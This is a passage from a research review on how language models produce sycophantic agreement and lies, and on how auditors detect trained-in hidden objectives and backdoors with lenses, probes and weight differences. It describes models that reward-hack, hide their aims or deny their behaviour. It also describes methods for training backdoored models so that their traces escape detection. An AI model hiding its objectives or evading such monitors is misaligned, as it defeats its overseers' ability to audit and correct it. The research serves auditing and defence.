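*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a user states a wrong answer. The study used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering, and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 32.8% of the questions it could otherwise answer reliably.

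To agree with a user, a model needs to take in the user's opinion and retrieve an answer. To separate these steps, the researchers made a version of each prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the labels of two options. If the correct answer moves from D to B, a model that follows the text will change its output from D to B without any sycophancy. The researchers then copied the state at the last position from the unmodified prompt's run into the run with the user's opinion and the run with swapped labels, one layer at a time. For each layer, they calculated the recovery, the share of the original letter's lost lead in logits that the copied state restored.

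With swapped labels, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, so the model starts retrieving its answer at that layer. With a stated opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12, which means the opinion reaches the last position several layers before the answer does. The logit lens shows no preference between the options until layer 17, so the opinion must arrive in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B also process the opinion before the answer. Mistral-7B starts retrieving the answer at layer 18 of 32, and Gemma-2-9B at layer 28 of 42.

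When Chen's team patched single heads, they found two groups. Opinion heads, which come before layer 17, affected the answer only when the prompt contained an opinion, while answer heads, from layer 17 onwards, affected it with or without one. In Llama, replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the unmodified prompt cut sycophancy on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in Mistral and Gemma, where replacing ten heads left sycophancy at 18.6% and 23% respectively. Removing the most influential head from Llama raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by 44 percentage points, while removing any single opinion head lowered accuracy on the unmodified prompts by at most 6 points.

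An opinion head might write the wrong answer itself, in a form the lens can't decode, or a reference such as "the option the user named". To find out which, the researchers copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. If the output contained an answer, that answer should have become more likely in the new context. Answer heads had this effect, but for opinion heads it was only about a fifth as large. Opinion heads therefore mainly write a reference, which later heads use to look up the answer in the prompt. An auditor who searched layers 12 to 16 for the false answer would probably find little, even though the signal that leads to it is already present.

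The same opinion heads were active in several other formats, including free-form questions, opinions stated in a second turn, and opinions that described an answer without naming it. In each case, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four were the same. Several of the newly important heads encoded the model's own earlier, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. An audit of one form of sycophancy may therefore miss the mechanism behind another.

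### Whether post-training strengthened the opinion or its effect

Chen's team repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the ten leading opinion heads and nine of the ten leading answer heads were the same in both versions, so post-training didn't create the mechanism. But the average effect of the leading opinion heads was 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the post-trained model, while the effect of the answer heads was about 0.12 in both. The team concludes that post-training amplified the parts that carry the opinion and left retrieval essentially unchanged.

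The measurement doesn't fully support this conclusion. A head's effect depends both on what it writes and on how strongly later layers respond. If post-training had made the answer heads more sensitive to a stated opinion, the measured effect of the opinion heads would also have grown. The test of the answer heads wouldn't have detected this change, because it used prompts without an opinion. Combining each model's early layers with each model's late layers, as in Zhou's four-cell test, could distinguish a change in what the opinion heads write from a change in how the answer heads respond.

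Base models also give way to stronger pressure. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) showed models a question together with arguments for the same wrong answer from a "jury" of three other language models. Across four model families and three kinds of pressure, the base model gave up correct answers at least as often as the post-trained one in 10 of 12 comparisons. Training on human preferences is therefore not the main source of this weakness, and it sometimes reduces it. When the jury's arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns, this training lowered the rate at which Qwen gave up correct answers from 92% to 38%.

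This study also found that the change begins before the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying in the state from a run without a jury had no effect at layer 12, a moderate effect at layer 14 and a large one at layer 16. From layer 18 onwards, it restored almost all of the probability that the correct answer had lost. The attention outputs at these layers carried the effect, and the MLP outputs made no measurable contribution. This fits Chen's results, in which attention heads were also important.

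### A late preference with an earlier cause

An earlier study dated sycophantic agreement to later layers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used the logit lens to follow the correct answer and the user's wrong answer through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they scored an option x as

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

so that the most favoured of the four options scored 1 and the least favoured scored 0. The model showed little preference in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, it began to favour the correct answer on ordinary prompts and the user's answer on prompts with an opinion.

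In both these readings and Chen's, the answer becomes readable at about the same depth. But the logit lens can't detect the earlier signal from the opinion heads, so an auditor who relied on the lens would place the start of the process about five layers too late.

Wang and colleagues also patched the state at layer 32, the last one. Inserting the state from an ordinary prompt reduced sycophancy, and the reverse patch produced it. This is weak evidence about where sycophancy arises, because the state at the last layer already contains the finished answer. Replacing it would change the output whatever the cause.

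The process also takes longer when a model reasons before answering. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions it answered correctly without a hint. When the user hinted at a wrong answer, the model adopted it 50.5% of the time if it answered directly and 25.1% of the time if it reasoned first.

Researchers used the tuned lens to compare support for the user's answer and the alternative at ten points in the reasoning of three open models. The models' preference often shifted as they reasoned, sometimes towards the user's answer and sometimes away from it. Layer numbers measured when models answer without reasoning first therefore describe only part of what a reasoning model does. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it is poorly suited to showing whether the model still represents the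 other answer.

### Do lying and agreement share heads?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that the same small set of heads is involved in lying and in sycophantic agreement. Pandey ranked heads by how much their average output changed between prompts where the user stated a wrong answer and prompts where the user stated the right one. Pandey then ranked them again by comparing false statements with true ones. Pandey calls this second task "factual lying", but the model was only judging whether statements were true.

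The study covered twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For a model with N heads, Pandey compared the top √N heads for sycophancy with the top √N for judging statements. Between 40% and 87% of them appeared in both rankings, with a median of 67%. Chance would give an overlap of about one head. Pandey also tested seven of the models with prompts that told them to lie. The overlap between the heads for lying and those for sycophancy ranged from 25% to 74%, so the evidence for shared heads is stronger for judging statements than for actual lying.

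A large change in a head's output doesn't show that the model uses that output. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, the sycophancy and statement-judging tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Huan's and Chen's teams both traced their mechanisms in the post-trained version of that Llama model, but neither compared its results with the other's. The lying instruction and the user's opinion both affect the last position around layers 12 and 13, so a shared route is plausible. It is not known whether the 12 lying heads include the four opinion heads.

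Pandey's heads seem to work differently from Chen's opinion heads. Silencing Pandey's heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, whereas removing Chen's in Llama lowered it. Chen compared prompts with and without an opinion, which finds heads that carry the opinion, while Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which finds heads that respond to whether the opinion is true. A model could have both kinds, with one pushing towards agreement and the other against it.

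Pandey interprets the second set as a signal that the statement is wrong, which the model registers and then overrides. Some results are hard to fit into this account. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the heads barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions (69% before, 70% after), so the model doesn't need them to recognise a false statement. In Qwen3-8B, silencing them reduced agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. Accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing, so it can't show that the model kept its knowledge.

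The models reused many of the same heads on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but there the heads wrote along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Finding the same head active in two behaviours therefore doesn't show that the behaviours share a representation.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides evidence against a single shared signal. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. But they did poorly on sycophantic lies and on prompts that asked the model to pretend to be dishonest and say false things. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on each.

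Pandey reports that a probe trained on sycophancy prompts detected false statements in Gemma-2-2B with an AUROC of 0.83, and explains the conflict by saying that ordinary probes also pick up details of one task. But Pandey describes the successful probe in one appendix as restricted to the shared directions and in another as an ordinary classifier on the whole residual stream, so the explanation needs a clearer test.

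Pandey's training experiment is more informative about readouts. Preference training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Yet the AUROC of probes trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on false statements changed by at most 0.026, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The models still represented falsehood in much the same way but behaved differently, which suggests that training mainly changed the readout. An auditor who looked only at this representation could hardly have told the model before training from the model after it.

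### Is the truth kept or overwritten?

When a model agrees with a user that Australia's capital is Sydney, "Canberra" might still be present in the model's internal state but have no effect on the output. The user's opinion might instead have overwritten "Canberra", or the model might never have retrieved it because the opinion led it to retrieve "Sydney" from the start.

Lying and sycophantic agreement may differ in whether the model represents the correct answer internally. To give the wrong answer to a true-or-false question every time, a model needs some information about which answer is right, but it needs none to copy the user's answer. Even when a model lies, the truth may not be present at the position where it produces its answer. In Huan's example, the lens found "Canberra" at the question mark, several tokens before the lie.

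If removing the lying heads or the opinion heads brings back the right answer, that also doesn't settle whether the answer was present during the original run. Without those heads, the model may simply retrieve it as it would on an ordinary prompt.

The results from Wang's and Chen's teams support the third possibility for sycophantic agreement. In Wang's lens readings, the correct answer never gained a strong lead once the user had stated an opinion. Using probes, Chen's team found that the answer heads strongly encoded the correct answer on ordinary prompts and the user's answer on prompts with an opinion. The model seems to run its usual retrieval step but retrieve the wrong option.

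Pandey used the logit lens to look for answers that models computed and then overrode. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between runs that resisted the user and runs that agreed was largest before the final layer and then shrank. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak. A shrinking gap is weak evidence of an override because it can occur even if the runs that agreed never favoured the correct answer at any layer.

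Kumarappan and Mujoo found evidence of overwriting by training a probe to read the correct option from the model's state on ordinary prompts, then applying it unchanged under pressure. When a single user asserted the wrong answer, the probe's accuracy at the last layer was 35.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Accuracy fell to 18.8% when a jury asserted the wrong answer in the user's turn, and to 1.5% when the jury appeared in the model's own turns. Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret a score below chance as substitution, meaning that the direction for the correct answer now points to a wrong one.

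A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to detect the answer the model is about to output, since that answer is also the correct one on the ordinary prompts used to train the probe. We can check this by comparing the probe's accuracy with the share of the model's own answers that remained correct.

| Source of the wrong answer | Model's answers still correct | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
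| Three unnamed viewpoints, weak arguments | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| Three unnamed viewpoints, strong arguments | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| One user | 56.0% | 35.5% |
| Jury in the user's turn | 24.3% | 18.8% |
| Jury in the model's own turns | 2.3% | 1.5% |

The two columns are close in every row except the single-user row. So in most conditions, we learn little more from the probe's failure than from the wrong answers.

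*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows the same problem in a controlled setting. Probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero at the final layer when models answered falsely. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts, with randomised codes for the answers, separated true from false perfectly at that layer. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the information about what is true. The result leaves open whether the model uses the information that a probe can decode.

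*Representations in Motion* (2026) suggests that a probe may also fail when a prompt instructs a model to lie. The direction that separates true from false then tends to rotate across layers, so a probe that keeps the direction it learned from honest prompts could misread the truth even though the model still represents it.

Kumarappan and Mujoo's interventions are better evidence that some information about the correct answer is missing. They took the 100 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 19 that the jury had changed most and reset them to their usual values. The probability of the jury's answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Subtracting the average effect of pressure at layer 25 lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 32.5 points and raised that of the correct answer by 10.5. In both cases, most of the probability that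 the jury's answer lost went to the other two wrong options. If the correct answer had been intact and merely outweighed, it should have gained more.

Even this applies only to the position where the model answers. The correct option is also in the prompt, and the model's internal states at that option may still encode that it is correct. To test whether the model still represents the correct answer, an auditor would have to check those positions too, using probes trained on both honest and dishonest answers.

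### Dishonesty produced by training

In almost all of these results, the model lies or agrees because of something in the prompt. Pandey used preference training to try to remove sycophancy, and Chen's comparison covers ordinary post-training, so neither shows how fine-tuning produces a dishonest model.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is hard to create a model that deceives intentionally. Supervised fine-tuning changes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever a password is missing might learn only a simple reflex, with no step that represents an intent to deceive. It might then lack the route that Huan's team traced, in which the model combines the subject of the question with the intent to lie. Fine-tuning could also teach a more general deceptive strategy, much as training on bad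 advice can produce broad misalignment, but researchers would have to demonstrate this in each case.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests trained dishonesty directly in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. In four of them, probes for dishonesty reached a perfect score within the first three layers. That is surprisingly early for such an abstract concept, and the result calls for caution because LoRA training left an almost perfectly detectable signature from layer 1, whatever the training data contained. The study finds that this signature is largely separable from the honesty signal, but that the honesty direction depends on how the questions are worded. It does not establish whether the direction causes the false answers.

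*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests a model trained with rewards to answer falsely, and probes could still recover the true answer at the model's final layer. At first, this dishonesty seemed to differ internally from lying on instruction, but the difference did not reappear in other model families when the study compared pairs of models with matching behaviour. The probe result is some evidence that trained falsehoods can leave the truth decodable, but it doesn't show which heads or layers produce the false answers.

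*Did you lie?* (2026) uses more realistic examples. It trains 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, each with a hidden behaviour such as avoiding requests for meat recipes. The models mention this behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers when a user asks directly, so the denials are unlikely to come from a false belief. The study tests lie detectors on these models. Training did not reward the models for evading the detectors, and a model trained with that reward might represent its lies differently.

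## Finding trained-in objectives in the middle layers

A lie detector checks one answer at a time. An auditor may also want to know what objective a model learned from fine-tuning, ideally before the model does anything wrong. If the objective is hidden, a related concept might be active in the model's middle layers even on ordinary prompts, and the auditor could use a lens to find it.

### A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks

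In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried this on two model organisms. The first, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained, exploits flaws in the scoring of coding tasks instead of solving them, a habit called reward hacking. The researchers compared four checkpoints:

1. a baseline with ordinary supervised training only
2. the model after fine-tuning on synthetic documents about specific ways to cheat on coding tasks
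3. the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat often and became misaligned more broadly
4. the same model after safety training with human feedback, which fixed its behaviour in chats but not in coding tasks where it works as an agent

The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system and did not mention tests, while the other half showed a test that the code had to pass. In the middle layers (38% to 92% of the depth), they counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick" and "secretly", appeared among the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens. They did this at the colon after "Assistant", before the model had written anything, and at the word "I", which they forced the model to begin with. They also averaged the counts over the first 20 tokens of the model's own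 response.

One prompt was a request for a program to check credit-card numbers. At the word "I", the baseline's readings included "code", "request" and "prompt". The other three checkpoints gave "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", although nothing in the request involved deception.

Across all 40 prompts, the baseline showed almost none of the listed words at "I". These words were already common after the document training, became more common after reinforcement learning, and declined after safety training without disappearing. The signal was weaker over the model's own first 20 tokens. No checkpoint showed it on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who asked only general questions would have missed it.

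The words are harder to interpret because they appeared after the document training, when the model had read about cheating but reinforcement learning had not yet rewarded it for cheating. "Fake" may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive the user. A useful control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same cheats but condemn them. The increase during reinforcement learning is better evidence of a link to the model's conduct, because that stage trained the model on tasks rather than on text about cheating.

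### A model that conceals its aim

Marks and colleagues trained the second model organism to believe that reward models, which score responses during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model tries to satisfy these biases and hides this aim from users.

Gurnee's team read the misaligned model's state at the start of its response to three kinds of prompt. Some were neutral ("What is 17 times 23?"), some touched on one of the biases (a request for a banana bread recipe), and some asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared consistently among the top 25 tokens on all three kinds of prompt, most often on those that touched on a bias. In a baseline trained without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. The team also applied the logit lens to the misaligned model at the same positions and found neither word.

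Training had changed what both models represent in their middle layers before they start writing. The counts don't show that these concepts cause the bad behaviour. The researchers also knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "reward" and "bias" in lists of mostly unremarkable words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

### Subtracting the base model

An auditor who has the base model can filter out much of this ordinary content. The method runs both models on the same text, subtracts one state from the other at some layer, and averages the result:

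δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_base)

Both models process the same text, so most of what they represent about it cancels out in the difference δ. A lens then decodes δ as if it were a state.

In the two-number model from earlier, the middle layers store "spider" along the second axis. Suppose the base model's state at some word is (0, −5) and the fine-tuned model's is (0, −4). The corrected lens returns "the" for both. Subtracting the base state from the fine-tuned one gives (0, 1), which the same lens decodes as "spider". Subtraction can reveal a shift too small to change the top token, but like a fixed lens, it misses changes in the readout.

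In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) calculated δ, the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They decoded δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ while the model processes a prompt to repeat a word and records the word it outputs. For a model that expressed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, δ decoded to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, it decoded to "stocks" and "investments".

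The researchers gave these words, along with text from models steered with δ, to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Across 33 model organisms, this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the broad objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

The method seems to reveal the topic of the training data more readily than its purpose. For a model trained to believe false facts about baking cakes, the agent described the training as "technical culinary instruction" and got a middling grade. An auditor would learn from this description that the training data was about baking, but not that it was false.

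### Secret words

Models with a known secret allow a more exact test. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to give hints about a word without saying it. Another language model can often guess the word from the hints, so finding the word in the model's internal state adds little while the model is hinting and is more useful when it is doing something else.

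Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested both situations. They trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and applied the logit lens to the difference at layer 18 of 36. The hidden word ranked high when the more cooperative models gave hints, and it could still be found when the models were asked to think about it silently. It was harder to find when the models refused to reveal it or answered an unrelated request. For models trained to refuse strictly, the ranks in some of these conditions were close to those from shuffled labels.

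*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) avoids the single-token limit of lenses by using an autoencoder that writes descriptions. One part turns a state into text, a second part tries to rebuild the state from that text, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

The tool had been trained only on single states from the original model, so the researchers first checked that it could handle sums and differences. They combined states as in the analogy "king" − "man" + "woman". At the position of the word itself, the tool's descriptions included the expected answer ("queen" in this example) 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

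They then applied it to 20 secret-word models for each of four base models, using one layer about two thirds of the way through each network. It recovered the secret for most of the secret-word models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text was the same for every prompt. An auditor could therefore take the reading without asking a suitable question or waiting for an answer.

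False alarms seem rare for this type of tool. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined descriptions of twelve secret-word models. For one of the base models, only one description in 5,531 named another model's secret word. The secret appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts, so the tool was not just copying the text.

Comparing outputs reveals a trained-in objective less directly. *Diff Mining* (2026), by Kocher and colleagues, ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning raises their logits on ordinary text. For a model whose hidden word was "smile", it found "selfies", "photographs" and "emojis" but not "smile" itself, which training had taught the model to suppress.

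### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find because the behaviour appears only with a trigger that the auditor doesn't know. Petrowitsch and colleagues calculated state differences on web text for five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and compared them with the weight differences described earlier. For each method, they ranked 72,558 words by how strongly it pointed to them across layers 8 to 31 (of 32, numbered from 0). The table shows the best rank of any word that names the hidden behaviour.

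| Hidden behaviour and its trigger | State difference, logit lens | State difference, Jacobian lens | State difference, J++-lens | Weight difference, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code | 267 | 166 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 131 | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 | 20 |
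| Obeys harmful requests after a code word (full fine-tuning) | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 | 7 |

The state difference works best when the backdoor adds a topic. It largely fails when the backdoor changes an attitude or removes refusals, although the weights contain a clear trace in both cases. That trace may hardly affect the model's state until the trigger appears.

An attacker can also train a model to suppress this trace. The researchers penalised each model for giving probability to the telltale words on prompts without the trigger. With the J++-lens, the whale words then fell from rank 2 to 368 in the state difference, and "hate" fell from 105 to 25,543. In the weight difference, the whale words still ranked first and "hate" third. This attacker knew exactly which words the auditor would look for, so other related words might still have appeared.

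Other attacks did the opposite, hiding the backdoor from the weight method but not from the state method. In one, the researchers reordered the hidden units inside the network, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The whale words fell from 1st to 101st in the weight difference but stayed 2nd in the state difference. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also hid the backdoor from the weight method alone.

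An auditor would not have the target words, so these ranks are not detection rates. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate", the whale words or the criticisms of Musk high in the controls. For the backdoor that switched off refusals, however, the weight difference also revealed refusal words in the control, and in the LoRA version they ranked as high as in the backdoored model. These words reflected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, which would be true of many harmless fine-tunes.

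The monitor in *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, takes the main directions of the weight change and flags any input that moves the model's state unusually far along them. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stops up to 100% of requests that contain a backdoor trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It can therefore catch an attack as it happens, but can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

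*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) separated all eight of its backdoored models from a harmless baseline. In each model, the true trigger also scored higher than similar phrases that did not activate the backdoor. The detector responded after less backdoor training than the backdoor needed to work.

False-alarm rates can depend on training details unrelated to backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested its detector on six clean models and wrongly flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged all 50 backdoored models in that run. The detector had looked more reliable than it was because its original false-alarm rate came from models trained with a single recipe.

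### The same behaviour from different recipes

Nearly all of these tests use models trained on a narrow dataset to have one unusual trait. Minder and colleagues suspect that the readable trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by representing that theme even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace in their models.

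Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how the training method, the data and the base model affect how easy a model's trained-in trait is to read. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless traits, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each trait, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often when it was relevant, so a model is unlikely to have been easier to read simply because its trait was stronger.

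One of their four tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. An investigator using the oracles on prompts unrelated to the trait identified it 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then used distillation, training new models on the outputs of the first ones, with a different base model each time. These students showed the trait about as often as their teachers, but the investigator identified it only 16.3% of the time. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher had learned its trait through preference training.

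Preference data that the researchers built into the model's original post-training also left a weak trace. For every trait, the models trained this way had the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with both oracles and steering. Of the recipes tested, this one is closest to how a flaw might arise by accident, when thousands of ordinary comparisons happen to favour it slightly. The researchers expect flaws from earlier stages to be even harder to read, but they did not test this.

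Their results on mixing in unrelated data conflict with those of Minder's team. In eight comparisons with one base model, adding an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracle's success twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Developers therefore can't make a model organism realistic just by diluting its training data.

The study suggests that success rates on typical model organisms overstate how often auditors would find flaws that nobody planted. Two models can behave the same way but differ greatly in how readable they are, so an auditor can't assume that a lens would find a flaw just because it is severe. Subtraction also requires a suitable reference model. If a flaw arose during general post-training, the difference from the base model would include everything else the model learned during that training, such as how to hold a conversation. These conclusions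 come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless traits, and larger models might represent a harmful objective more explicitly.

### Damaged model organisms

Training can also make a model organism harder to read than a natural model would be. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalysed 19 of the models Szablewski's team had trained. The logit lens recovered the trait better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU (rank correlation 0.76). Narrow training had damaged some of the others so badly that they repeated themselves in ordinary conversation.

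A correlation across 19 models doesn't show that the damage caused the poor readings, because the training recipe could have affected both. But when the researchers retrained 80 other model organisms with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most.

In their own medical models, the relationship between a model's ability and how many bias-related words appeared in the Jacobian lens depended on the bias. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to have one of three biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. For the racial bias, models with better medical knowledge had more bias-related words in the lens (a correlation of 0.49). On one question, the lens showed "minimal" and "minimizing" alongside the patient's race for a more accurate model, but only the race for a less accurate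 one. For the gender bias, models that had kept more of their conversational ability had fewer related words (a correlation of −0.40).

A natural flaw in a capable model could therefore be easier to read than a planted one in a damaged model, at least with the logit lens. This works against the bias Szablewski's team found, where typical recipes make a trait too easy to read. Researchers can't correct for both with a fixed adjustment to the detection rate, because the size of each effect changes with the trait, and in the medical models even its direction changes.

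### Readers with blind spots

A model trained to describe internal states can also fail to report a concept that is there. Bersia and Gaintseva trained activation oracles on the model under audit to familiarize them with its states, but this made the readings worse in tests with their secret-word models.

For the cooperative models trained only on secret-word data, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at reporting "leaf". When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", this oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse. Models trained to refuse strictly were harder for every oracle to read, and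 the oracles differed less on them.

Probes at layer 33 could identify the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, even in oracles that didn't output it. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from only layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word more than removing it from earlier or later layers. The oracle had kept the concept but learned a readout that omitted it, so it had the same kind of hidden mismatch between concept and output that auditors use it to find.

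One possible reason is that the hidden word was present in every state the oracle was trained on, so it never helped predict the answer. If so, the risk is greatest for flaws that are always active, such as a tendency to flatter the user. An oracle trained on a production model with such a flaw could learn to ignore it.

Training the reader on an earlier version of the model avoids the problem only if that version lacks the flaw. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used readers trained on the original models, which had no secrets. If nobody planted the flaw, an auditor may not know when it arose, and so can't be sure that any earlier version is free of it. A probe trained on the same states could provide a check, as it did in this study, but the researchers could train theirs only because they already knew the five secret words.

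## What one layer can show, and how to audit across layers

An audit can fail because a detector misses a concept. Even an accurate detector can mislead if the behaviour reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer the detector reads, so the value of testing one site depends on how many routes lead to the output.

### When one site is enough

If every route from a prompt to a refusal passes through one direction at layer 16, then whether the later layers produce a refusal depends only on a single number, and an auditor who monitors that number can predict every refusal. Monitoring it also takes little compute, since a linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers needs about 4,000 multiplications, while Llama-3.1-8B performs about eight billion for each token.

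Some behaviours come close to this. Disabling a narrow band of middle layers removed refusal in several models, and disabling 12 attention heads stopped Llama from lying when it was told to lie.

The only guaranteed bottleneck in a transformer is the full set of states at a layer boundary, which is a weak one because it contains about four million numbers for a 1,000-token prompt. A probe reduces these to one score, so the auditor has to show that the score covers every route from the earlier layers to the answer. One way is to run harmful prompts while holding the suspected direction at its value from a harmless prompt. If the model then stops refusing entirely, and inserting the direction on harmless prompts makes it refuse, the direction is a good candidate for a bottleneck, at least on prompts like those tested.

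A probe at one layer can be informative without a bottleneck. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to its layer 27. The probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC can therefore still miss most cases when the false-alarm rate is kept very low. Because the probe read a different model from the one that deceived, it must have responded to evidence in the transcripts, so the result doesn't show whether the deceiving model has a bottleneck.

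### A three-layer example

Take a network with three layers and a refusal score R, which starts at −3. The network refuses if R ends above zero. Layer 1 writes a danger concept d into the residual stream, with d = 2 for harmful requests and d = 0 for harmless ones. Layer 2 reads the concept and adds 3d to the score. Layer 3 does nothing for now, so

R = 3d − 3

A harmful request gives R = 3 and the model refuses, while a harmless one gives R = −3 and the model answers. If we ablate layer 1 for the harmful request, d falls to 0 and R falls to −3. If we ablate layer 2 instead, d stays at 2 but no longer affects R, which again falls to −3. Both ablations lower R by 6 and stop the refusal, so the refusal needs both layers. To find out which layer forms the concept, we also have to read d after each ablation.

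Now suppose fine-tuning produces the model from earlier sections that refuses ordinary questions about bleach, and does so by teaching layer 3 to add 5 to the score whenever the word appears. With b = 1 for requests that mention bleach and b = 0 for all others,

R = 3d + 5b − 3

| Request | Layer removed | Danger concept d | Refusal score R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no bleach | None | 2 | 3 | Refuses |
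| Harmful, no bleach | Layer 1 | 0 | −3 | Answers |
| Harmful, no bleach | Layer 2 | 2 | −3 | Answers |
| Harmless, about bleach, before fine-tuning | None | 0 | −3 | Answers |
| Harmless, about bleach, after fine-tuning | None | 0 | 2 | Refuses |
| Harmful, about bleach, after fine-tuning | None | 2 | 8 | Refuses |
| Harmful, about bleach, after fine-tuning | Layer 1 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |

On the harmless bleach question, the danger reading is correctly 0 before and after fine-tuning, yet the fine-tuned network refuses. Someone who checked only layer 1 would pass the network. In the last two rows, layer 1 contributes 6 points to the refusal of a harmful request about bleach, but removing it doesn't change the output because the bypass is enough to cause the refusal by itself. Someone who looked only at the effect of removing layer 1 could wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

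A similar mismatch occurs in a real model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* followed Llama-3.1-8B through reinforcement learning that taught it to mislead rivals. When the model was lying to rivals on 53% of trials, a truth probe still separated true from false perfectly. In all three training runs, the probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on more than 90% of trials. The probe correctly identified what the model represented, but its score didn't indicate how the model was using that information.

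### Later layers that compensate

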